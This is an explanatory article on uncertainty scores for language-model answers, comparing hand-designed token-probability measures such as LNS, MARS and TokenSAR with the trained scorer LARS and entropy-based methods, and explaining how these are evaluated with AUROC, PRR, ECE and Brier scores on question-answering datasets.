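# Trained scoring functions and hand-designed confidence measures for the uncertainty of generated answers

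## What an uncertainty score for a generated answer is

Uncertainty estimation assigns a language model's answer a number indicating how far someone should rely on it. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, will usually answer a factual question whether or not its training equipped it to answer correctly, and its false answers read as smoothly as its true ones. Researchers call fluent output that is false or unsupported a hallucination. A search engine or a second model can help detect hallucinations, but uncertainty estimation relies mostly on the answering model itself. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) sort the evidence it uses into four kinds: the probabilities the model computed while writing, the agreement among several of its answers, its internal activations, and its judgment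 of the answer when asked.

Using the probabilities as evidence takes little extra computation, because the model has to compute them anyway. But it computes one for each small piece of text, and a user wants one number for the whole answer. Researchers at first combined them with hand-written formulas. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Not Design, Learn*, instead trained a small neural network called LARS (Learnable Response Scoring) to combine them, using answers labeled right or wrong. The main issue between the two approaches is what training gains over a formula and on which questions that gain holds.

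*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system uses the score. The model answers a question, a method computes a confidence score for the answer, and the system compares that score with a threshold that someone chose beforehand. The user sees the answer if its score reaches the threshold and "I do not know" if it doesn't. A system can also hold a doubtful answer for a person to check. For example, a help desk might use two thresholds, sending high-scoring replies straight out, blocking the lowest and passing those in between to staff. Choosing a threshold is a separate decision from computing a score. It depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much would be lost by withholding a right one, so the same scores could sensibly go with a strict threshold in a clinic and a lax one in a pub quiz.

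### Tokens, probabilities and answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute the probability of each vocabulary entry being the next token. A decoding rule picks one entry, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The token probability is the probability the model computed for the token the rule picked. An answer of twelve tokens therefore has twelve token probabilities, and none of them is the probability that the answer is true.

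A token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. Once a model has written "Burj", "Khalifa" is almost certain to follow, so its high probability gives almost no information about whether that building is the right answer. Any doubt about which building to name would have shown up in the probability of "Burj".

There are two common decoding rules. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and at low temperature the samples are much alike. The greedy answer is not always the most likely one, although papers often call it that. Yaldiz and colleagues use the name for the answer they get with sampling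 switched off. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a first token A and 0.4 to B, and the best second token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a two-token answer with probability 0.30, while the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36. The difference probably matters little for one-sentence factual answers.

### The scoring function and the method around it

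A scoring function turns one answer into one number. In its general form, it takes the question, the tokens of the answer and their probabilities. The simplest hand-designed ones use only the probabilities, which they multiply or average. Others weight some tokens more heavily. LARS is a scoring function that uses a trained network instead of a hand-designed formula.

The uncertainty method determines which answers the scoring function scores and how those scores are used. The simplest method, which Yaldiz and colleagues call Confidence, scores the greedy answer and reverses the sign, so that a high number means high uncertainty. Their Entropy method samples several answers, averages the logarithms of their scores and also reverses the sign. Semantic entropy also samples several answers, but it groups those with the same meaning and measures the spread over the groups. SentSAR gives more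 weight to sampled answers that resemble the others.

Any of these methods can use any of the scoring functions. Yaldiz and colleagues tested all four methods with four scoring functions, LARS and three hand-designed ones, which makes sixteen combinations for each language model and question set. Asking whether LARS beats semantic entropy is therefore ambiguous, because semantic entropy can be computed from LARS scores. The comparison has to specify which scoring function semantic entropy used and which method used the LARS scores. The methods also require different amounts of computation. Confidence needs a single answer, whereas the sampling methods in these experiments needed five more per question, and semantic entropy also has to compare the samples in pairs.

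Kang and colleagues distinguish an uncertainty score for a question and a particular answer from a score for the question alone. Suppose a model is asked twice how many symphonies Sibelius composed, and replies "seven" and then "eight". A question-level score is the same for both replies, so it can show that the model is uncertain about the question but cannot rank one reply above the other, as scores for individual answers can. This distinction blurs in testing, because Yaldiz and colleagues, following earlier work, check every method against the correctness of the greedy answer, including methods that compute their score from five sampled answers. Doing so is reasonable if uncertainty about a question goes with error on it, which it often does, but it means the score is used to judge an answer that the method may never have scored.

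### Why free text is harder than labels

Uncertainty estimation is older than language models, and much of it was developed for classification, where a program assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. A classifier that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and horses gives each picture three probabilities, one per label. If the largest is 0.95, that is the probability of the predicted label, and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 is a natural measure of uncertainty. A language model has no fixed list of answers, and Kang and colleagues point out that it produces a new probability distribution at every token, so there is no obvious way to apply the same calculation to a whole answer.

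One difficulty is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, yet the model divides its probability between them. Suppose it gives 0.5 to the first wording, 0.3 to the second and 0.15 to others that also name Paris. It has put 0.95 on Paris, but no single wording gets more than 0.5. If the model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 to contradictory answers on another question, the probabilities are identical but its uncertainty about the answer is much greater. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing what the answers mean, which is why semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. Answers can still vary harmlessly after grouping, because some questions have several acceptable answers with different meanings. Such uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data, is called aleatoric, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which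 comes from limitations of the model.

The product of the token probabilities tends to shrink as an answer grows, because each probability is at most one. If every token has probability 0.9, the product is 0.73 for a three-token answer and 0.28 for a twelve-token answer, although the model is equally confident at each step. A rule that simply multiplies the probabilities would therefore penalise an answer for being a full sentence. Averaging over the tokens removes that penalty, but easy words, such as those that repeat the question, can then hide a low probability on the one word that determines whether the answer is correct.

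A probable answer is not necessarily true, because a token's probability measures how well it continues the text, which depends on many things besides truth. Yaldiz and colleagues tested Llama2-7b-chat, a 2023 chat model from Meta, on TriviaQA questions. The model was about equally accurate on questions about dates and persons, but it gave higher probabilities to the date tokens. A year and a surname that both have a probability of 0.8 therefore do not justify the same trust, and a formula that treats all tokens alike, or weights them only by importance, will not correct for this. The study used one model and one question set, so the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere.

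They also give an invented example in which a model is asked about the world's tallest building and answers, "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa with its lovely sight." The token "might" could have a high probability and so raise the score, although it expresses doubt. The phrase "with its lovely sight" has no bearing on whether the answer is correct, but its tokens also count toward the score. A good scoring rule would have to account for the words as well as their probabilities, which is the central argument for training one.

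Sampling more answers does not reliably show whether they are correct either. Kang and colleagues note that a low temperature makes a model's answers agree with one another whether or not the model has reliable knowledge. They also mention questions whose answers change with time, such as how many goals Lionel Messi has scored this year. A model without access to newer information can consistently give last year's figure, and its probabilities will not reflect that the figure is out of date.

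### Ranking and calibration

People may want an uncertainty score to rank answers, so that correct ones tend to be scored as more certain than incorrect ones. They may also want it to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

A score can rank answers well without being calibrated, or be calibrated without ranking them well. Suppose a model gives ten answers and seven are right. A scorer that assigns 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one ranks them perfectly, but anyone who read 0.98 as a probability would be badly misled about the three wrong answers. A scorer that assigns 0.7 to all ten is calibrated on this set but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Squaring the scores, or changing them in any other way that preserves their order, leaves the ranking exactly as good but changes the calibration.

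Which property matters depends on how the score is used. An editor who has time to check only the hundred most doubtful answers out of a thousand needs only a ranking. The scores must also be calibrated if a system shows users that an answer is "85 per cent likely to be correct", or weighs the chance of an error against the harm it would cause.

The literature uses the word "calibration" loosely. Yaldiz and colleagues define the goal of uncertainty estimation purely as ranking, so that a question should get a lower uncertainty than another if the model's most probable answer to it is more likely to be correct. Yet they claim "more reliable and calibrated response scores" in their abstract, and they call the labelled answers on which they train their scoring function, LARS, a calibration set. They report their main results in AUROC and PRR, which depend only on the order of the scores. These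 results are evidence that LARS ranks well, but they don't show whether 80 per cent of the answers that LARS scores at 0.8 are correct.

Kang and colleagues use "calibration" even more loosely, for any mapping of raw scores onto the interval from 0 to 1. One technique on their list rescales the scores so that the lowest observed score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It doesn't use the correctness of the answers, so its output looks like a probability but isn't one. Other techniques on the list do fit the scores to correctness labels. Elsewhere in the survey, they concede that the raw scores of most methods are hard to interpret as probabilities of being correct. When a paper in this field reports a "better calibrated" score, it therefore helps to check which measure its results use.

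### Four sets of questions

Most of the experiments on LARS and its rivals draw on a few public collections of questions with reference answers.

- TriviaQA comes from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, and contains 95,000 question–answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts.
- Natural Questions, which Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, released in 2019, consists of real queries to the Google search engine, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages.
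- WebQuestions goes back to Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*; the dataset host Hugging Face lists 6,642 pairs, mostly popular web questions about a single named person, place or thing.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve.

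Yaldiz and colleagues print sample questions from each set. They call the second set NaturalQA and the third WebQA. The table shows one question per set, with the number of questions in their tests.

| Question set | Sample question | Reference answer | Questions in the LARS tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | How many symphonies did Jean Sibelius compose? | Seven | about 9,000 |
| Natural Questions | when was the last time anyone was on the moon | December 1972 | about 3,500 |
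| WebQuestions | what character did natalie portman play in star wars? | Padmé Amidala | about 6,000 |
| GSM8K | Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May; how many in all? (shortened) | 72 | about 1,000 |

The reference answers can be wrong. Another of the WebQuestions samples asks for the name of Justin Bieber's brother and gives "Jazmyn Bieber", who is his half-sister, so a model that answered correctly could be marked wrong. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also found that reasonable people often disagreed about whether an answer in their own data was acceptable.

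TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions all have short questions whose answers are mostly names, dates and other small facts, while a GSM8K answer is a number reached by calculation. Moving a trained scorer from TriviaQA to WebQuestions is therefore a much easier test than moving it to GSM8K.

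## Hand-designed measures built from token probabilities

A hand-designed scoring function combines the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of the n tokens in an answer using a formula fixed in advance. The formulas differ mainly in how much weight they give each token. The older ones use the probabilities alone, while MARS and TokenSAR give a token more weight if removing it would change the answer's meaning.

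### Products, averages and weights

The plainest formula is the sequence probability:

sequence probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each factor is conditional on the tokens before it, so the product is the probability that the model writes exactly this answer when sampling at temperature 1. Papers that use it as a baseline call it maximum sequence probability (MSP), because they usually apply it to the greedy answer or to the most probable of several sampled answers. Some recent papers report the negative logarithm of this product for the greedy answer and call it G-NLL, which ranks answers in the same order.

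Length-normalized scoring (LNS) takes the n-th root of the product:

LNS = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Length-normalized scoring (LNS) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is the average log probability. In *MARS*, Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) credit it to Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales, who wanted to compare short and long answers fairly. Perplexity, an old measure in language modelling, is 1 divided by LNS, so a paper that tests perplexity tests the same ranking of answers.

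The minimum token probability is the lowest of p₁ to pₙ. This measure uses only the least probable token because one badly supported token can be enough to make an answer wrong. But a token can also have a low probability because the answer could be worded in several ways. If an answer could equally well begin with "It", "The" or a name, the model will give each of them a low probability, however well it has learned the fact.

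Yaldiz and colleagues write MARS and TokenSAR as two cases of a weighted product, in which each token has a weight w as its exponent. In logarithms:

log score = w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + wₙ log pₙ

Setting every weight to 1 gives the sequence probability, and setting every weight to 1/n gives LNS. Setting the least probable token's weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the minimum token probability. Whenever the weights add up to 1, the score lies between the lowest and highest token probabilities.

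Suppose someone asks where two painters met, and a model answers "They met in Lisbon" with token probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.40. Only the last token answers the question. The product is 0.34, LNS is 0.76 and the minimum is 0.40. Weighting the tokens by 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80 gives a score of 0.48. LNS therefore makes the answer look fairly safe, even though the model gave "Lisbon" a probability of only 0.40.

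Now suppose the model adds six tokens that only repeat the question, each with probability 0.98. The product falls to 0.30 and LNS rises to 0.89, though the doubt about Lisbon hasn't changed. The minimum stays at 0.40. The weighted product is also unchanged if the new tokens get zero weight, which depends on how the method computes its weights.

### How TokenSAR and MARS set their weights

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) noted in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* that in an answer such as "density of an object", the word "of" can contribute more uncertainty than "density". They checked how common this is with OPT-13b, an openly available model, on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. For each token, they measured its relevance to the answer's meaning and its share of the answer's total negative log probability. Most tokens had low relevance, and together these tokens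 accounted for most of the uncertainty.

TokenSAR, the scoring function they built in response, removes one token from the answer and compares the question plus the full answer with the question plus the shortened answer. A similarity model based on RoBERTa-large, a text-reading network much smaller than a chat model, rates how alike the two texts are from 0 to 1. The token's relevance is 1 minus that rating. After doing this for every token, TokenSAR divides each relevance by their sum, so the weights add up to 1. If the four tokens of the Lisbon answer had relevances of 0.04, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.64, their sum would be 0.80 and the weights would be the 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80 used above.

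MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring) also removes parts of the answer, but it works on phrases and uses a different judge:

1. It splits the answer into phrases, so that "William" and "Shakespeare" count together.
2. It masks one phrase and gives the question, the full answer and the masked answer to BEM, a model that Bulian and colleagues developed in 2022 to decide whether an answer matches a reference. The full answer takes the place of the reference. If BEM returns a value o close to 1, the phrase hardly mattered, so its raw importance is 1 − o.
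3. A softmax turns the raw importances into shares that add up to 1. It divides each value by a temperature, here 0.01, exponentiates the result and divides by the total.
4. Each phrase's share is split equally among its tokens, which gives every token an importance u.
5. The final weight is w = 1/(2n) + u/2, half of it uniform and half of it based on meaning.

Running BEM once for every phrase would be slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a network with 110 million parameters to find the phrases and their importance in a single pass. They estimate that it adds about 1.5 per cent to the computation and memory that a model with 7 billion parameters needs.

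The softmax makes MARS much more selective than TokenSAR. A phrase whose raw importance is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much of the meaning-based half, so one phrase can easily take nearly all of it. The uniform half limits this effect by giving every token some weight. Even if "Lisbon" takes the whole meaning-based half in the four-token answer, its total weight is only 0.625, and the MARS score is 0.55.

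The table gives the scores before and after the six extra tokens. The TokenSAR scores are based on an assumed relevance of 0.04 for each extra token, and the MARS scores on the assumption that "Lisbon" keeps the whole meaning-based half of the weight.

| Scoring function | "They met in Lisbon" | With six filler tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence probability | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| LNS | 0.76 | 0.89 |
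| Minimum token probability | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| TokenSAR | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| MARS | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Both weighted measures still rise when the model pads its answer, though much less than LNS does.

Bakman and colleagues compared MARS with LNS on five models and three question sets. They used AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they scored a single answer per question, MARS raised AUROC by 0.028 on average. The gain was about 0.05 on TriviaQA and little more than 0.01 on the web questions. On 415 medical questions, the gain was 0.005, from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical answers, which often run to several sentences, are harder for all such measures.

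Weighting phrases instead of single tokens raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.751 on TriviaQA with Llama2-7b. Bakman and colleagues also tried giving a phrase's whole importance to one of its tokens. Choosing the least probable token worked as well as sharing the importance equally among the phrase's tokens, but choosing the most probable one cut AUROC to 0.699. The most probable token is often the end of a name, such as "Khalifa" after "Burj", which is almost certain given the words before it.

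In the later tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, with one answer per question, TokenSAR beat LNS in all twenty combinations of five models and four question sets. MARS usually beat LNS too, but with Llama2-13b it scored below LNS on every set. Neither these tests nor the original tests of MARS included the plain product, so they show that weighting tends to beat averaging but don't show whether it beats multiplying.

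Duan and colleagues did test the product of token probabilities, using it to compute an entropy over five sampled answers. Across four chat models and two question sets, the average AUROC was 0.644 with length-normalized scores, 0.675 with plain products and 0.678 with TokenSAR. Skipping normalization therefore gave most of TokenSAR's advantage over length-normalized scores in these tests.

### Entropy and semantic entropy

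A score for one answer gives no direct information about what else the model might have written. Entropy-based methods get at this by sampling. In information theory, the entropy of a distribution is the average of −log P over all its outcomes, and it is high when many outcomes have similar probabilities. A language model can write far too many different answers to list, so researchers draw m of them, score each one and average:

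entropy = −(log S₁ + log S₂ + … + log Sₘ) / m

S can be any scoring function. When S is the sequence probability, the formula estimates the model's entropy. LNS, MARS and TokenSAR scores do not add up to 1 over all possible answers, so the same formula does not estimate entropy when S is one of them.

Plain entropy treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, adds a grouping step. A second model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, checks each pair of answers in both directions, and two answers belong together if each implies the other. The method adds up the scores in each group to get totals G₁ to Gₖ. In the form that Bakman and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues give, it then averages over the groups:

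semantic entropy = −(log G₁ + log G₂ + … + log Gₖ) / k

If three sampled answers have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their plain entropy is 1.40 (with natural logarithms), whatever they mean. Their semantic entropy is also 1.40 if all three contradict one another, but it is 1.26 if the first two agree and 0.11 if all three agree.

This version weights every group equally, however many samples it contains. If four samples say "Paris" with scores that add up to 0.90, and a fifth gives a stray answer with a score of 0.01, the semantic entropy is 2.36, higher than for the three contradictory answers above. A later variant ignores the scores and uses only the share of samples in each group, which reduces the effect of a single stray answer.

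The grouping can also be wrong. Duan and colleagues examined long answers to 120 questions by hand and judged about 37 per cent of the second model's decisions to be undesirable. Their alternative, SentSAR, uses degrees of similarity instead of yes-or-no grouping. It raises each sampled answer's probability in proportion to the answer's similarity to the other samples and to those samples' probabilities, then averages the negative logarithms. In their tests on chat models, SentSAR reached an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.653 for semantic entropy. Adding TokenSAR's weights to SentSAR gave 0.724, so the token weights did not help there.

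A handful of random samples may also miss meanings that the model would produce fairly often. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) steers the sampling towards answers that differ in meaning, and reports better results than earlier methods on several sets of free-form questions.

Sampling and comparing answers takes time. Duan and colleagues measured 5.28 seconds per question for entropy with five samples and 6.78 seconds for semantic entropy, so generating the answers took most of the time and comparing them took the rest. The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of samples. Checking every pair in both directions takes 20 runs of the second model for five answers and 90 for ten. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026)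 tested Qwen3.5-4B, a recent small model, on questions about medical records. Semantic entropy used 430 generated tokens per question, while methods that need one answer used 43.

Semantic entropy's extra computation improved results in the tests by Bakman and colleagues. With ordinary LNS scores, it outperformed a single answer scored with MARS in all fifteen comparisons, by 0.06 on TriviaQA with Llama2-7b, although they describe the single-answer method as competitive. Using MARS instead of LNS scores inside semantic entropy added only about 0.007 on average. The choice of scoring function seems to matter most when there is only one answer to score.

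### What a fixed formula misses

Yaldiz and colleagues argue that existing formulas may miss how the words of an answer affect one another, and that designing a formula by hand to capture everything relevant would be extremely hard. Their example of a hedged answer, "might be Burj Khalifa", shows a problem that better weights would not fix. If every token in the answer has a probability above 0.8, any weights that add up to 1 give a score above 0.8. The weights determine how much the probability of "might" counts, but they cannot make the score reflect the doubt that the word expresses.

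They also object to using unadjusted probabilities, because Llama2-7b-chat gave higher probabilities to dates than to persons, even though its accuracy on the two was similar. They grouped answer tokens by what the tokens named, then compared each group's average probability with the model's accuracy on questions whose reference answer was of that kind. Other kinds showed similar mismatches.

Part of that gap may come from the way the model writes numbers. Llama 2 splits them into single digits, and the "1" and "9" of a twentieth-century year are easy to predict, which would raise the average for dates. Whatever the cause, correcting for each kind of answer by hand would require labelled answers to determine the size of each correction. Once those are available, it is natural to learn the whole rule from them, as LARS does.

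A further objection concerns language. TokenSAR needs a model that rates the similarity of sentences, and MARS needs one that judges answers, and good versions of these may not exist for languages with few resources. Bakman and colleagues tested MARS only in English. When Yaldiz and colleagues translated TriviaQA and computed entropy for Llama3-8b, the two measures fared differently:

| Scoring function inside entropy | Turkish | German | Spanish |
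| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LNS | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.701 |
| MARS | 0.695 | 0.728 | 0.723 |
| TokenSAR | 0.720 | 0.758 | 0.750 |

MARS gained almost nothing in Turkish, which builds words very differently from English. TokenSAR clearly outperformed LNS in all three languages, so the objection applies to MARS more than to weighting in general. All three languages are widely written, so these results provide little evidence about smaller ones.

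### Why people still use them

Fixed formulas need no labelled answers. A team can compute LNS on a new model's first reply, but it can train a scorer only after a person or another model has marked a large number of replies right or wrong. The product, LNS and the minimum need only the token probabilities, which some commercial services supply even though they keep the model private.

The scores from hand-designed measures are also easy to inspect. If TokenSAR gives "They met in Lisbon" a score of 0.48, anyone can see from the weights that the score depends almost entirely on the 0.40 probability of "Lisbon". LARS loses this readability, which Yaldiz and colleagues list among its limitations.

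Nobody fits these formulas to a particular collection of questions, so they cannot pick up its peculiarities. This is one reason the plain product of token probabilities is a useful baseline when the questions change. The simple formulas have this advantage more fully than the weighted ones. MARS and TokenSAR use helper models trained on particular data, and a designer could have chosen a different temperature from 0.01 or an uneven split in MARS.

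### Fixed measures since 2025

Researchers continue to propose new fixed measures, and some improve on the older ones, though mostly by a modest amount. Recent tests differ on which older measures are the strongest baselines.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) retested many existing measures on question answering, constrained writing and code in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. They conclude that weighting tokens by meaning is counterproductive in most settings. They also find length normalization harmful nearly everywhere, except when the task is to detect scrambled input.

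Their results on question answering support the conclusion about weights better than the one about length. TokenSAR was among the three best measures in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for G-NLL, the plain product, and 13 per cent for perplexity, which ranks answers as LNS does. But semantic entropy was in the top three in 56 per cent of cases with length-normalized scores and only 13 per cent without them. The length of the answer, used alone as an uncertainty score, was there in 31 per cent of cases, more often than perplexity or the minimum token probability. The ranking depended heavily on how the researchers decided which answers were correct.

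In *CoCoA*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite on length. They tested three base models (models without chat training) on question answering, translation and summarization, and scored the most probable of several sampled answers. They evaluated each uncertainty measure by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers helps no more than discarding answers at random and 1 if it works perfectly. Perplexity beat the plain product in eight of nine combinations of model and task. For example, with Llama 3.1 on question answering, perplexity had a PRR of 0.532 and the product 0.395. Perplexity also beat semantic entropy and the full SAR method, which combines TokenSAR and SentSAR, in all nine combinations.

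The two studies used different tasks, models and ways of choosing the answer to score, any of which could explain the disagreement. Their conflicting results suggest that neither the product nor the average is a safe default, so researchers should compare a new method with both.

Vashurin and colleagues think that methods such as semantic entropy do badly because they average over all the samples, and the average may poorly fit the one answer the user sees. Their method, CoCoA, multiplies the uncertainty of that answer by its average dissimilarity to the other samples. An improbable answer that also differs from the other samples therefore gets a high uncertainty, and agreement lowers it. The perplexity version improved on perplexity alone in eight of the nine combinations, by about 0.03 PRR on average over all nine. Unlike perplexity, it needs additional samples.

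Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, also sample several answers but do without any comparison of meanings. Their measure, PRO, keeps the K most probable answers, with probabilities p₁ down to pₖ, and computes

PRO = −log pₖ − [p₁ log(p₁/pₖ) + … + pₖ log(pₖ/pₖ)]

The formula comes from a lower bound on the entropy. Every answer outside the top K has a probability of at most pₖ, so its −log P is at least −log pₖ. Replacing these unknown terms with −log pₖ can therefore only lower the total. PRO decides how many answers to keep by dropping any whose probability falls below a threshold.

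Across five models and three question sets, PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the plain product, 0.646 for the average log probability and 0.618 for semantic entropy. Two of the fifteen combinations of model and question set, both with Llama2-13B, accounted for about two thirds of PRO's gain over the product, and three combinations with the Falcon models showed no gain.

PRO also involves more fitting than its name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each model and question set, using about 100 validation questions, and the values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. They recommend 0.4 when no validation data are available.

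Some of PRO's success may come from agreement between samples rather than from probabilities alone, because repeated answers lower its uncertainty score. In one of the PRO paper's worked examples, the model's ten answers to a question about the sixth president of the United States include "John Quincy Adams" three times, each with probability 0.455. The printed score of 0.404 counts all three, whereas counting the answer once would give 1.36.

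Zhu and colleagues propose Logit Magnitude, a measure based on logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities. Converting logits to probabilities keeps only the differences between them and discards their overall size, which Logit Magnitude uses. Zhu and colleagues compute a value for each token from its largest positive logits, average the highest values in the answer, and treat a high result as a sign of uncertainty. The method can also stop early, once several tokens in a row have not changed the set of highest values.

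On Qwen3.5-4B, the early-stopping version had an AUROC of 0.770 for questions about medical records, compared with 0.667 for semantic entropy. For questions about news articles, semantic entropy was slightly better, at 0.761 compared with 0.750. The early-stopping version failed with Llama3 on the medical records, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated logits. They compared it with semantic entropy and several other methods, but not with LNS, MARS or TokenSAR, so how much it improves on those is unknown. MARS was still in use in 2026, when *LUMOS*, a study that traces a model's knowledge back to its training data, adopted it as the measure of uncertainty.

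## How uncertainty scores are tested

To test an uncertainty measure, researchers have a language model answer a set of questions. They score each answer with the measure, mark it right or wrong, and calculate how well the scores fit the marks. Changing either the calculation or the marking procedure can change which measure looks best.

### What the test measures show

To illustrate the usual calculations, suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, where a higher score means more confidence.

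AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with a tie counted as half. Here five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The exception is the right answer at 0.5 and the wrong one at 0.6. Halving every score leaves the order and AUROC unchanged, but it lowers the mean score from 0.62, close to the 0.60 share of right answers, to 0.31. Anyone who read the halved scores as probabilities would expect 69 per cent of the answers to be wrong, when only 40 per cent are.

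Models can also get a good AUROC without being any better at expressing doubt. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on multiple-choice questions. In one of its methods, a second model reads the answer and rates how much doubt the wording expresses. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the second model tended to rate such answers as highly uncertain. Many of these answers were wrong, so the small models got good AUROC values.

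For the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), the calculation starts with all five answers, of which 3/5 are right. Discarding them one at a time, lowest score first, leaves 3/4, 2/3, 2/2 and 1/1 right, and the average of the five values is 0.803. A perfect ordering would average 0.870 and random rejection 0.600. PRR places the measure between the two:

PRR = (0.803 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600) = 0.75

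Halving the scores doesn't change PRR either. Unlike AUROC, PRR gives extra weight to mistakes among the most confident answers. The orders right-wrong-right-right-wrong and right-right-wrong-wrong-right, listed from most to least confident, both have an AUROC of 4/6, but their PRRs are 0.38 and 0.57. In the first order, the wrong answer in second place stays in the set through most of the rejections and lowers the average accuracy of the remaining answers each time.

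Yaldiz and colleagues report PRR as well as AUROC because they consider AUROC sensitive to an imbalance between right and wrong answers. However, changing the share of right answers does not change AUROC on average, although the estimate becomes noisy when right or wrong answers are rare. PRR in this form does depend on that share, so comparing PRRs between models of very different accuracy is risky.

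An advantage of PRR is that it can use partial marks. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) calculates PRR from marks anywhere between 0 and 1, so it needs no cutoff between right and wrong. The paper also reports negative values when a measure does worse than chance. Yaldiz and colleagues seem to report such values as 0, since one of their baselines has an AUROC of 0.444 and a PRR of exactly 0.

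Expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether the scores work as probabilities. It sorts the answers into M groups by score and compares each group's mean score c with its share of right answers a. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group:

ECE = (n₁/n) × |a₁ − c₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |a_M − c_M|

ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If all five answers form one group, the original scores have an ECE of 0.02, because the average score, 0.62, is close to the fraction of correct answers, 0.60. Splitting them into two groups at 0.5 gives 0.10. With ten groups of equal width, the number Tao and colleagues use, each answer is in its own group and the ECE is 0.34. Real tests have thousands of answers, so the effect is smaller, but groups with few answers still make ECE unreliable. Tao and colleagues therefore also report adaptive ECE, which moves the boundaries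 so that the groups hold similar numbers of answers.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, doesn't require grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the scores and the outcomes, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the original scores, this is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 5 = 0.15. The expected Brier score is lowest when each answer's score is its true probability of being right, so both poor ranking and poor calibration raise it.

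The table also includes a scorer that gives every answer a score of 0.60, the overall accuracy. Higher is better for AUROC and PRR, and lower is better for ECE and the Brier score.

| Test measure | Original scores | All scores halved | 0.60 for every answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| PRR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| ECE, two groups | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

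The constant scorer has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the halved scores, although the halved scores rank answers far better. A Brier score alone doesn't show whether ranking or calibration is at fault, and it varies with the difficulty of the questions. For example, if a model is right 95 per cent of the time, giving every answer 0.95 produces a Brier score of about 0.05.

The difference between ranking and calibration also appears outside toy examples. Tao and colleagues found that well-calibrated models did not necessarily rank their errors well. Many uncertainty measures can't be tested for calibration without conversion, because ECE and the Brier score need numbers between 0 and 1, and semantic entropy, for example, can exceed 1. Average recall error is meant to test whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions works on another, which none of these other calculations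 tests.

### Marking the answers

Marking a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing letters, but marking free text requires a correctness function, which labels the model's answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same as the reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. If the reference is "Lisbon", it rejects "They met in Lisbon". It is therefore usable for short answers but nearly useless for long ones.

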